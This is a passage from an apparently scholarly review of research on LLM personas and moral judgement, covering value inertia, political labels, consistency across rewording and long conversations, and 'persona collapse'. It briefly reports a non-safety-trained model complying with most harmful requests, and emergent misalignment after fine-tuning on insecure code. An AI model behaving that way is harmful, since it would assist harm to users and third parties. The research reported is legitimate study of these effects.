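None of the eleven attributes in the inertia study was political. Kim, Kwon and colleagues compared politics directly with demographic attributes in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025). The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 such dilemmas and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2. They used 14 one-line personas in seven opposed pairs, covering age, education, gender, income, politics, religion and culture. The political pair was "a conservative person"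 and "a progressive person".

The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as the number of people, their ages and their social status. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often a persona spared one side than the other, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. They then measured the distance between two opposed personas as

D = √Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two personas' preferences on factor i. If two personas differed by 0.4 on social status and by 0.1 on each of the other eight factors, D would be about 0.49.

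GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, the largest distance among its seven persona pairs. Real conservatives and progressives barely differed on these dilemmas. The biggest human differences were between age groups and between men and women. Without a persona, GPT-4o tended to spare people of higher social status over those of lower status, but the progressive persona reversed this. No human group reversed the general preference on any of the nine factors.

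Political personas also produced large distances in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but those models moved more than GPT-4o on all the other pairs too. The Llama 2 results are especially doubtful because the model gave usable answers to 93% of dilemmas without a persona, but to only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person. Its preferences under those two personas are therefore based on a few hundred dilemmas, which may not be typical. GPT-4o gave usable answers to about 90% of dilemmas or more under every persona, so its result is much more reliable, although it depends on a single wording of each persona.

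*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) tested six kinds of persona attribute and found that political ideology and personality had the strongest effects on GPT-4o's initial moral judgements.

### Political labels and political biographies

The effect of a political label also depends on its direction. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate their agreement with statements about the five moral foundations on a six-point scale. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an open model with few safety restrictions. They answered with no persona, from the perspective of someone with a "liberal" or "conservative" ideology (in the American sense), and as fictional people. The researchers wrote 14 liberal and 14 conservative biographies for these people, using US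 survey data on the traits that go with each ideology. One describes a 61-year-old hardware shop owner in Iowa whose "Protestant values emphasize hard work and family responsibility".

The table gives the average change from the answers without a persona, in points on the six-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Foundation | "Liberal" label | "Conservative" label | Liberal biographies | Conservative biographies |
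|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.17 |
| Fairness | −0.20 | −0.34* | −0.36* | −0.68* |
| Loyalty | −0.76* | +0.13 | −1.11* | +0.47* |
| Authority | −1.59* | −0.04 | −1.84* | +0.90* |
| Purity | −1.67* | −0.16 | −1.85* | +0.73* |

The label "liberal" cut the models' agreement with statements about authority and purity by more than a point and a half, while "conservative" changed only their agreement with statements about fairness. The conservative label may have had little effect because the models already agreed strongly by default. Without a persona, they agreed with statements about all five moral foundations more strongly than either liberals or conservatives had in a 2009 human study. This doesn't show that the models are conservative, since a general tendency to agree with statements would have the same effect. Agreement with statements about harm hardly changed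 in any condition, which fits the inertia results.

The conservative biographies shifted the models' answers where the label alone hadn't, but too far. On both authority and purity, the models scored nearly 1.4 points above real conservatives (effect sizes of 2.64 and 2.30), whereas with the label alone they had been within half a point.

The cause of the overshoot is less clear. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe the biographies in one place as demographic personas and in another as additions to a stated political identity. Some biographies also mention values directly. The experiment therefore can't show how far age, occupation or place alone would move the answers.

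These studies suggest that political personas shift moral answers more than most demographic ones. That isn't surprising, because a political label already summarises many moral and social opinions, while an age or an income doesn't. Among the ordinary demographic attributes, religion comes closest to politics in its effect, and it also carries moral content. But a large shift isn't necessarily accurate. Liberals and conservatives differ on the moral foundations, so a model that plays them should change its answers there. They barely differ on whom a car should spare, yet GPT-4o also changed its answers to that question.

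### Stating the moral outlook

A persona can describe a moral outlook directly, without mentioning demographics or politics. Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona who cares most about preventing suffering, protecting vulnerable people and treating everyone fairly, and another who cares most about loyalty, institutions and tradition. They added two differences: how much higher the second persona scored on average for loyalty, authority and purity, and how much higher the first scored for harm and fairness. Each foundation's score can vary by 30 points, so the largest possible total is 60.

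The total was 32.6 for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B, so the personas clearly shifted these models' ratings. However, the personas come close to stating the right answers. A model told that protecting the vulnerable matters most can rate care for the vulnerable as extremely relevant mostly by repeating the persona. Andersen and Dichas sensibly treat the result as a check that the models can follow a persona. The total also combines both groups of foundations, so it doesn't show how much the ratings for harm and fairness moved, where Lee and colleagues found the most inertia.

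### Possible causes of inertia

Lee and colleagues suggest that both pre-training and post-training contribute. In pre-training, a model learns to produce likely text, and the most likely text about cruelty condemns it. Large collections of web pages also over-represent Western sources, which tend to stress individual rights more than loyalty or authority. Post-training rewards answers that seem safe and fair to raters, whose judgements reflect the norms of their own cultures. This account is plausible and fits Sorensen's report that instruction tuning makes models worse at adopting other people's judgements, but the inertia study doesn't test it. A direct test would compare one model's responses to the same personas before and after post-training.

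Two studies of moral training hint that models have some moral leanings before safety training. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, began with a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. This starting model complied with over 90% of harmful requests in a safety test, yet it endorsed virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, on 93% of questions. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, found that a small Qwen3 model also leaned towards virtue ethics before they trained it to favour one ethical theory. It had previously seen only a modest set of examples, divided equally among three theories. Neither study shows whether safety training makes such leanings harder to change.

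Inertia may also be partly intentional. Developers want a model to keep condemning cruelty even when a user assigns it a new character. For someone who wants a range of moral views, the inertia is a bigger problem on questions about authority or tradition, where thoughtful people disagree, than on whether cruelty matters.

### Prompting compared with training

Developers can also train a model to hold an ethical outlook, so that it needs no persona prompt. Del Pinal and colleagues did this with four constitutions: consequentialist (judging acts by their results), deontological (judging them by duties and prohibitions), virtue-ethical, and "subordinate" (serving human authority). For each constitution, they had a larger model criticise and rewrite replies to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time to rob a shop. They trained each model on 500 rewritten replies and 500 ordinary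 helpful ones, then asked whether it would endorse 360 statements about ethics, a kind of question that hadn't appeared in training.

Consequentialist training raised agreement with utilitarianism from 61% to 82% and cut agreement with deontology from 63% to 13%. Deontological training cut agreement with utilitarianism to 16% but left agreement with deontology at 63%. When the safety examples covered only harassment, deontological training raised agreement with deontology to 96%. Agreement with virtue ethics started at 93%, so it had almost no room to rise. The subordinate model became less likely to endorse deference to authority, mostly because it hedged; it openly disagreed with only 5% of the deference items.

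Surprisingly, a few hundred refusals could affect a model's general ethical beliefs. But it is easier for a model to endorse a moral theory than to apply it. For example, a model could agree that only consequences matter and still tell someone not to lie to a landlord, without considering who would benefit.

An and Du tested models' decisions on dilemmas with two possible actions, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to determine which action each ethical theory favoured. They trained Qwen3 by reinforcement learning on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed, rewarding it for choosing the action a given theory favoured and for using that theory's characteristic vocabulary. On 50 new dilemmas, with a prompt that mentioned no theory, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue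 ethics did not improve on the starting score of 0.586.

These scores exaggerate the change somewhat. The formula compares the model's agreement with all three theories and magnifies the differences, so a score is not the share of dilemmas in which the model chose the favoured action. An and Du also report the best score from any point in training, which they chose using the same 50 dilemmas they tested on. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined. Even so, the utilitarian result shows that training can change both a model's stated beliefs and its decisions in unfamiliar dilemmas.

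Neither study ran the same test on the untrained model with a persona prompt, so they can't show that training moves moral judgements further than prompting does. There is better evidence that trained characters last longer. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one. When users tried to make the models drop the character, the trained characters held up better than those created with system prompts or with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal state while it runs. However, most of the 11 were styles of conversation, and the tests measured manner more than moral decisions.

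A persona's persistence matters less in polyphonic prompting than in a public chatbot, because the person running the personas has no reason to break them. Training also requires a separately tuned version of the model for each persona, whereas a prompt can be rewritten in a minute. Training is worthwhile mainly when a prompt can't produce the outlook at all, or when the persona has to stay consistent through a long argument with others.

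## Whether a persona answers consistently

Suppose a utilitarian persona tells Dana not to lie to the landlord, because false references make all references less useful. Its consistency can be tested in four ways, and it can pass any one of these tests while failing the others. The first is whether it gives the same advice when someone sends the identical prompt again, and the second is whether it does so when Dana tells the story in different words. The third is whether its advice fits its stated principle, so that it never excuses a lie out of loyalty to a friend. The fourth is whether it still reasons as a utilitarian fifty messages later, while helping Dana draft the reference.

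Running the same prompt several times matters most when comparing personas. If a nurse persona answers yes and a chaplain persona answers no, the difference may come from the personas or from random token sampling. It means little if the nurse persona's own answer changes between runs.

### The same prompt, asked again

Costa and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in 15 models from six families: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama. Each model answered the MFQ as each of the 100 PersonaHub personas. The researchers sent each item in a separate request so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and repeated every pairing of persona and item ten times at a temperature of 0.1.

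Let σ_pq be the standard deviation of the ratings that persona p gives to question q over the repetitions, and let σ̄ be the average of σ_pq over all personas and questions. Moral robustness is its inverse:

R = 1 / σ̄.

For moral susceptibility, let μ_pq be persona p's mean rating on question q, and let τ_q be the standard deviation of those means across the personas. Then S is the average of τ_q over the 30 questions:

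S = (1/30) Σ_q τ_q.

Suppose three personas have mean ratings of 2, 3 and 4 on one item. The overall mean is 3, the squared distances from it are 1, 0 and 1, and the square root of their average is 0.82. A model with that spread on every item would have an S of 0.82. For robustness, suppose a persona gives an item a rating of 3 nine times and 4 once. The standard deviation is 0.32, and a model whose personas all varied that much on every item would have an R of about 3.2.

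Across the 15 models, R ranged from about 3.3 to 108, while S ranged only from about 0.66 to 1.04. The table shows five of the models. Its last column, S × R, is the spread between personas divided by the typical spread of one persona's repeated ratings.

| Model | R | Spread within one persona (1/R) | S | S × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 12 |
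| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2.3 |

Even for DeepSeek V3, which has the lowest ratio of the 15 models (2.3), the personas differed from one another more than twice as much as each varied from run to run. So the variety in these scores isn't just sampling noise. But at that ratio, a single run can easily put two similar personas in the wrong order.

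Because S compares personas one question at a time, it also helps show whether personas move models less on harm and fairness, which the work on value inertia left open. They did in these 15 models, where S averaged 0.63 for harm and 0.55 for fairness, compared with about 0.91 for the other three foundations.

These robustness figures hold only for a very low temperature. For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues could read the probabilities of the digits 0 to 5, so they calculated both measures at other temperatures. Robustness dropped quickly as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed much less. At a typical chat temperature, the ratio should therefore be lower than the table shows.

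A low temperature doesn't guarantee stability either. *PICon* (2026) asked personas basic questions about themselves, reset the conversation and asked again. Agreement between the two sessions varied widely across persona systems. Making the model always choose its most probable token didn't reliably improve agreement when the questions came in a new order. Consistency also depends on the type of question. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), repeated answers from personas agreed 96.4% of the time on what is socially appropriate, but 90.7% on what the persona would personally do.

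### What sets robustness and susceptibility

Robustness and susceptibility were almost uncorrelated across the 15 models (r ≈ −0.03). Model family accounted for about 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and model size had no visible effect. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines robustness, since developers differ in how they post-train. Susceptibility varied little and showed no clear family pattern, so the researchers attribute it mainly to pre-training, for which developers use much the same text.

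The first inference is plausible, but models from one family usually share more than their post-training. They may also have similar architectures, pre-training data and serving software, and a comparison between families can't separate their effects. The second inference is weaker. Family accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, but with so few models, chance alone would produce a figure at least that large about one time in seven, so the result is too uncertain to show whether family matters.

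Costa and Vicente (2026) test this more directly in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned one copy each of two GPT and two Qwen models on code with security flaws. Earlier work had found that such training makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. They fine-tuned a second copy of each model on secure code as a control. Both copies then answered the MFQ as the same 100 personas.

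Training on the insecure code raised susceptibility by 37% to 112%, depending on the model, and cut robustness by 75% on average. Training on the secure code cut robustness by 60%, so even harmless extra training can make a persona's answers much less repeatable. These results support the view that later training affects robustness, but they also show that susceptibility can change after pre-training. Pre-training may still largely determine susceptibility. When Costa and Vicente used gentler settings to fine-tune two Qwen models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, susceptibility rose by only 4% to 16%, and several of those increases were small compared with their margins of error.

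The experiment also shows why a high S isn't always desirable. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating in 19% of its answers before it was trained on insecure code, and in 73% afterwards. The personas' averages had moved apart because the ratings had become more extreme, so a model that portrayed every mild traditionalist as an extreme one would also get a higher S.

### The same dilemma in different words

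The largest test of rewording used no personas, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on presentation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B each judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Another model then rewrote the stories without changing the conflicts, and two reviewers agreed that the conflict was the same in all 100 rewrites they checked.

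| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| An added line of self-criticism, self-defence or others' opinions | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instruction to judge | 55.0% |

For comparison, when the models judged each unedited story three times, they gave mixed verdicts on 8.3% of the stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits add little beyond this noise. This slightly understates the effect of the edits, because three verdicts are more likely to include a disagreement than one new verdict is to differ from the usual one. For GPT-4.1, small edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, although only 3.9% of the stories got mixed verdicts on repetition. Changing the point of view, however, clearly has a much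 larger effect than the noise.

The last three rows come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict. This gives extra weight to stories where everyone or no one was at fault, which were the least stable, so the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary stories. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. An experiment that puts its personas in the system prompt and its no-persona question in the user's message would mix this effect with the persona's.

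One narrator had questioned his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Perhaps the models treated his confidence as evidence about his character, as a human reader might. A persona that answers Dana differently when she sounds defensive is responding to more than the dilemma, though it isn't necessarily malfunctioning.

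Older models were sensitive even to how the options were labelled. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study of self-driving-car dilemmas but changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This often reversed the model's apparent preferences.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five newer models with their reasoning mode on and off (or at its lowest setting). The test included ten dilemmas, each worded two ways and calling for a yes-or-no verdict. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the ten pairs in both modes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 went from ten matches to nine when they reasoned, while the other three didn't change. With only ten pairs, one changed verdict moves the score by ten percentage points, so the comparison can't show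 whether reasoning makes verdicts more or less consistent. The high scores are encouraging, but yes-or-no verdicts leave less room for change than the Reddit study's categories.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models on their smaller sample and found that 19.4% of verdicts changed, so reasoning hadn't removed the problem. In Madur's full set of 100 scenarios, reasoning changed the ethical theory a model named as its basis more often (9% to 19% of scenarios) than it changed the verdict (1% to 9%). Anyone who collects reasons as well as verdicts from personas should therefore check that the reasons are stable too.

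### Advice that fits the stated principle

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tests whether models keep to one ethical theory when the wording of a prompt changes. The researchers wrote four scenarios and, for each, three prompts in the spirit of each of three theories: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three small open models answered all 36 prompts. With help from Gemini, the researchers translated the replies into statements in formal logic about what is necessary, possible or obligatory, then looked for conflicts between replies to the same scenario under the same theory.

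The study's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from a single scenario under deontology, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. Seven of the nine pairs of replies conflicted. The results for all the scenarios add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. The rates were 25% for deontology, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics.

Even the lower figures probably overstate the inconsistency, because the prompts contained only hints of a theory, not instructions to adopt one, and the hints pointed in opposite directions. One prompt described lying to the mother as breaking a universal duty to tell the truth, while another described telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Each ended with the question of whether that action was morally correct. Deontologists disagree about such conflicts of duty, and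 the two questions were about opposite actions.

Nokhiz and colleagues also define a conflict very broadly. In the paper's example, both of Llama's replies stated that the right choice depends on the circumstances. They counted the replies as inconsistent because one described what the choice depends on, while the other described what the person ought to weigh. A fairer test would explicitly assign the theory and ask about the same action each time.

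In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 15,000 multiple-choice questions from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Each question offered four possible actions, each written to express a different value, such as security or achievement. In one condition, four models had to pick the action that best reflected a given value. In the other, they had to answer as a person who strongly held that value. The models picked the intended action 88.7% of the time in the first condition and somewhat less often in the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for achievement.

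So a persona with one clearly stated value usually acts on it, at least when someone has already written a matching action. The same study gives less reason to trust questionnaires. Ten models without personas rated how much each of ten values mattered to them, and these ratings correlated at only 0.32 with the values expressed in their choices. For 47 human participants, the correlation was 0.41. A persona's MFQ scores may therefore be a poor guide to what it would tell Dana.

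A persona can also appear to follow its principles when it is only giving the model's default answer. *ANIMASK* (2026) compares characters in simulated stories with the same model without its persona. At about 75% of decision points, the default action fitted the persona. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her supremacy above any moral restraint. At a point where her persona called for force, she backed down, and so did the model without the persona. *ANIMASK* also reports that characters can describe their personas accurately in interviews and still make the default choice. A test of persona fidelity therefore needs cases where the persona's answer should differ from the default.

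### Staying in character over a long exchange

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one. As the conversations got longer, the models showed less of the characters' knowledge, style and personality, and their answers became more like those they gave without a persona. This generally happened faster when the user asked for help with tasks, such as planning a trip, than when the user interviewed the character about itself. Even the longest conversations fitted well within what the models could read at once, so lost text wasn't the cause.

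*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that found drift within eight rounds. It also describes a proposed explanation, that the persona prompt has less influence relative to the text after it as the conversation grows. If that is right, repeating the prompt periodically should help. The work of Maiya and colleagues suggests another option, training the character into the model.

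A persona's descriptions of itself may not reveal that its behaviour has changed. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and held 18-turn conversations with them. Between turns 6 and 18, the strongest personas' ratings of their own symptoms rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale, while ratings by three language models that read only the conversation fell by 3.5 points. The personas still described themselves correctly but showed less of the described behaviour. These weren't moral personas, but the result suggests that giving a persona a questionnaire at the end of a long moral discussion is a poor way to check its consistency.

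In moral conversations, the model's default character may drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that this drift is greatest when users work through emotional problems or discuss the model's self-awareness. Dana's conversation could easily become emotional, and the persona might then fade into something other than the usual assistant.

In a debate between personas, a changed verdict may therefore come from a good argument or from a fading persona.

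### Consistent but no wiser

Developers can train a model to be more consistent without improving its judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small version of Gemma 4 argue each one under five ethical theories, in the persona of a philosophical scholar. The model wrote eight arguments per prompt, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged better. The researchers then tested it on new material:

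| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever party that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training more than halved the effect of option order, and indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But the model still agreed with the narrator almost as often as before, and it questioned the user's assumptions less. A persona like this would give Dana firm advice whichever option she listed first. If she began by saying that the landlord had no right to know about the missed rent, the persona might well base its advice on that claim.

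De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, once per version of the method, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The model's increased acceptance of the user's framing appeared again when a larger model scored the replies. They also put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. This reduced the effect of option order further, to 2.1%, and made the model side with the narrator less often. However, the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

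## Why many personas can produce few distinct moral outlooks

Dana could ask a hundred personas about the reference, get a steady answer from each, and still hear only two or three positions. Xiao and colleagues use the term "persona collapse" when differently described personas cluster into a few patterns of response. They tested for it on eight models, using the 1,144 personas that passed their screening, each with 26 attributes. Four of the models were general-purpose (Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3), and four had extra training for role-play.

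Each model adopted each persona to take the Big Five Inventory (a personality test), write three self-introductions and judge 131 moral scenarios. The scenarios came from *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, which selected everyday relationship conflicts that had divided human annotators. Ratings ran from 1 (the narrator was in the wrong) to 5 (the others were). Xiao and colleagues could compare the personality results with answers from 2,058 Americans, but they had no human comparison group for the moral scenarios.

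### Measuring variety

The personality test has 44 statements, so a respondent's ratings define a point in 44-dimensional space. The human respondents form a cloud of points, and a realistic set of personas would form a similar one.

Coverage is the share of the human cloud that the personas reach. Around each person, the researchers draw a sphere that extends to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour, and they check whether any persona falls inside it:

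Cov = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[dⱼ ≤ rⱼ].

N is the number of people, rⱼ is the radius of person j's sphere, and dⱼ is the distance from person j to the nearest persona. The bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The Hopkins statistic, H, measures how evenly the personas spread out. The researchers pick some random locations in the region and the same number of random personas, then calculate

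H = U / (U + W),

where U is the total distance from the locations to their nearest personas, and W is the total distance from the chosen personas to their nearest fellow personas. In a random scatter, the two totals are similar and H is about 0.5. If the personas form tight clumps, each has a close neighbour while most random locations lie in the gaps. Average distances of 9 and 1, for example, give an H of 0.9.

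Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many independent ways the answers vary. Doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a flat sheet. The estimate comes from how quickly the distances to successive neighbours grow:

LID = −1 / [(1/(k − 1)) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)],

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and i runs from 1 to k − 1. Coverage can be high when LID is low, because a thin line of personas can wind through most of the human spheres.

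The effective number of answer options, also known as the inverse Simpson index, needs no human data. If p_c is the share of personas that choose option c on one question, then

E = 1 / Σ_c p_c².

If 90% of personas choose one option and 10% choose another, E is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.22. If they choose all five options equally often, E is 5. Xiao and colleagues calculate E for each question before averaging, which avoids the pooling problem in the inertia index.

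| Respondents | Coverage | H | LID | Options used, personality | Options used, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 | no data |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
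| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 2.86 |

Coverage, H and LID in the table refer to the personality test, where no model matched people on every measure. Qwen3-4B covered 80% of the human neighbourhoods but had only half the human LID. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers were varied and evenly spread, yet they came close to those of only 6% of the people. CoSER-Llama-8B used only the ratings 1, 3 and 5, and 84% of its answers were 3.

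The persona prompts may explain part of the clustering. Five of the 26 attributes are the personality traits that the test measures, and each prompt gives them as low, neutral or high, which allows only 3⁵, or 243, combinations. A model that followed only these labels, and followed them exactly, would produce clusters that varied in about five dimensions, and six of the eight models have an LID between 4.6 and 6.8. People's traits don't come in three levels, so the comparison with people partly measures how coarsely the researchers described the personas.

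### Narrow and noisy moral answers

The effective number of options on the moral scenarios ranged from 1.20 for Qwen3-4B to 4.27 for CoSER-Llama-8B. In 17 of the 131 scenarios, every Qwen3-4B persona gave the same rating. This near-unanimity is suspicious because the human annotators disagreed about who was at fault.

A higher number isn't necessarily better. A model that chose every rating uniformly at random from the five options would score close to 5. Its LID would also be high, because random answers to different questions vary independently. CoSER-Llama-8B had the highest moral LID of the eight models and the widest use of options, so its apparent variety may be mostly noise.

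Xiao and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the persona by calculating how much of the variance political ideology explained. It explained at most 0.5% in any model, and even this figure overstates the effect, since four ideological groups among 1,144 personas would explain about 0.26% by chance. The researchers also analysed gender, country and social class, but not religion or personality, which could account for some of the variation. Separating that variation from noise would require running each persona several times on each scenario, as Costa and colleagues did.

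Xiao and colleagues collected repeated samples of the self-introductions. Differences between personas accounted for only 17% to 51% of the variation in features such as vocabulary, hedging and emotional words. The rest was variation between texts by the same persona.

The moral prompt may also have weakened the personas' effect. It tells the model to answer entirely from the persona's perspective, then describes it as an "impartial, third-person observer" and asks for a single number. A model could reasonably take this as an instruction to set the persona's background aside.

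*Synthetic Socratic Debates* seems to contradict the ideology result. It found that political ideology and personality had the strongest effects on the same 131 scenarios. However, it used larger models and personas with fewer attributes, so fewer other attributes could influence the judgments alongside ideology. The two results may also be compatible, because with 500 personas and 131 scenarios, even a difference that explains less than 1% of the variance can be statistically significant. The personas mainly changed how much GPT-4o blamed the narrator, and every group's average stayed on the narrator-blaming side of the scale.

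Giving the model a side in the dispute had a clearer effect. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the other party. This suggests Dana could ask the model to answer as Luis, the landlord and a rival applicant before trying a hundred strangers with different ages and jobs.

### The attributes a model keeps

Xiao and colleagues propose that persona collapse is caused by attribute truncation, in which a model keeps the few attributes that are most salient as stereotypes and drops the rest. For example, if a model kept only gender, with three values, and country, with six, the 1,144 profiles would reduce to 18 types with an average of about 64 personas in each, no matter how much their jobs, religions and medical histories differed.

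Xiao and colleagues' main evidence is how often the self-introductions stated five of the attributes. Averaged over the eight models, the rates were 89% for gender, 86% for country, 57% for politics, 30% for age and 23% for social class. However, the researchers detected these mentions by searching for keywords, and one keyword for male personas is "he" followed by a space, which also occurs at the end of "the". Unless the search checked where words begin, almost any English text by a male persona would count as stating gender. The low rates for age and class are more credible, although a persona can reveal its class through a job or neighbourhood without naming it. The researchers acknowledge that a model may also use an attribute it rarely states.

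The moral results don't fit truncation very well. If the models had kept politics and gender, their ratings should have differed along those lines. But the four attributes together explained little of the variation in ratings, and in seven models the strongest contributed only 29% to 41% of that small amount (an even split would be 25%). The models may have dropped all four, or treated them as irrelevant to a quarrel between friends, which they often are.

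The evidence is stronger on political questions. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. The models mostly answered along party lines on every issue. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in their answers as in people's, and opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated.

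OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three models tested, had the most extreme results. Unlike the other two, it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, and having its earlier answers in context may have made it more consistent. Still, these results are no evidence that more capable models avoid the problem.

Differences between personas collapsed in different ways in the two studies. On party-political questions, the models divided personas into camps and lost the differences within each camp. On the relationship conflicts, ideology hardly mattered, and personas from opposite camps often gave the same rating.

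### Adding personas or detail

Sampling more personas doesn't solve the problem if the model keeps producing the same patterns. Xiao and colleagues recalculated the personality measures for samples of 50 to 1,100 personas. As the samples grew, coverage and LID improved little and clustering got slightly worse, because new personas were usually close to an existing cluster. The test covers only one method of writing personas, so it doesn't rule out gains from other methods.

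Adding detail to personas may even make them less distinct. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. They measured the average distance between personas in the model's internal activity as it answered questions of taste and opinion. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, this distance fell 59%, from 14.38 to 5.90, as attributes were added. Rewording the personas made little difference, and longer descriptions of the same attributes didn't consistently raise or lower the distance, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the fall.

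In self-driving-car dilemmas, gender combined well with other attributes, while adding political identity or income often made the model's answers match people's less closely. *The Assistant Axis* maps hundreds of character types inside chat models along a few dimensions, the main one being distance from the default assistant. This suggests why many characters might end up close together.

Post-training may contribute. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a fall of about 35% in the base version of the 72-billion-parameter model, compared with 59% after instruction tuning. But post-training can also strengthen a persona's effect. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven small open models before and after post-training, changing one of 57 persona attributes at a time. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of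 171 combinations of attribute and question type, although the effect of gender shrank in all three question types. Perhaps post-training strengthens the response to a single attribute but makes several attributes in one prompt interfere with each other. Neither study tests this directly.

Common ways of varying personas' answers mostly add noise. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid the party line, and invented life stories. These weakened the excessive correlations between issues, but in one model, Qwen3.8-27B, they also made personas contradict themselves. When asked the same question twice, the personas switched sides in 15% to 18% of cases, compared with 8% for people asked ten days apart.

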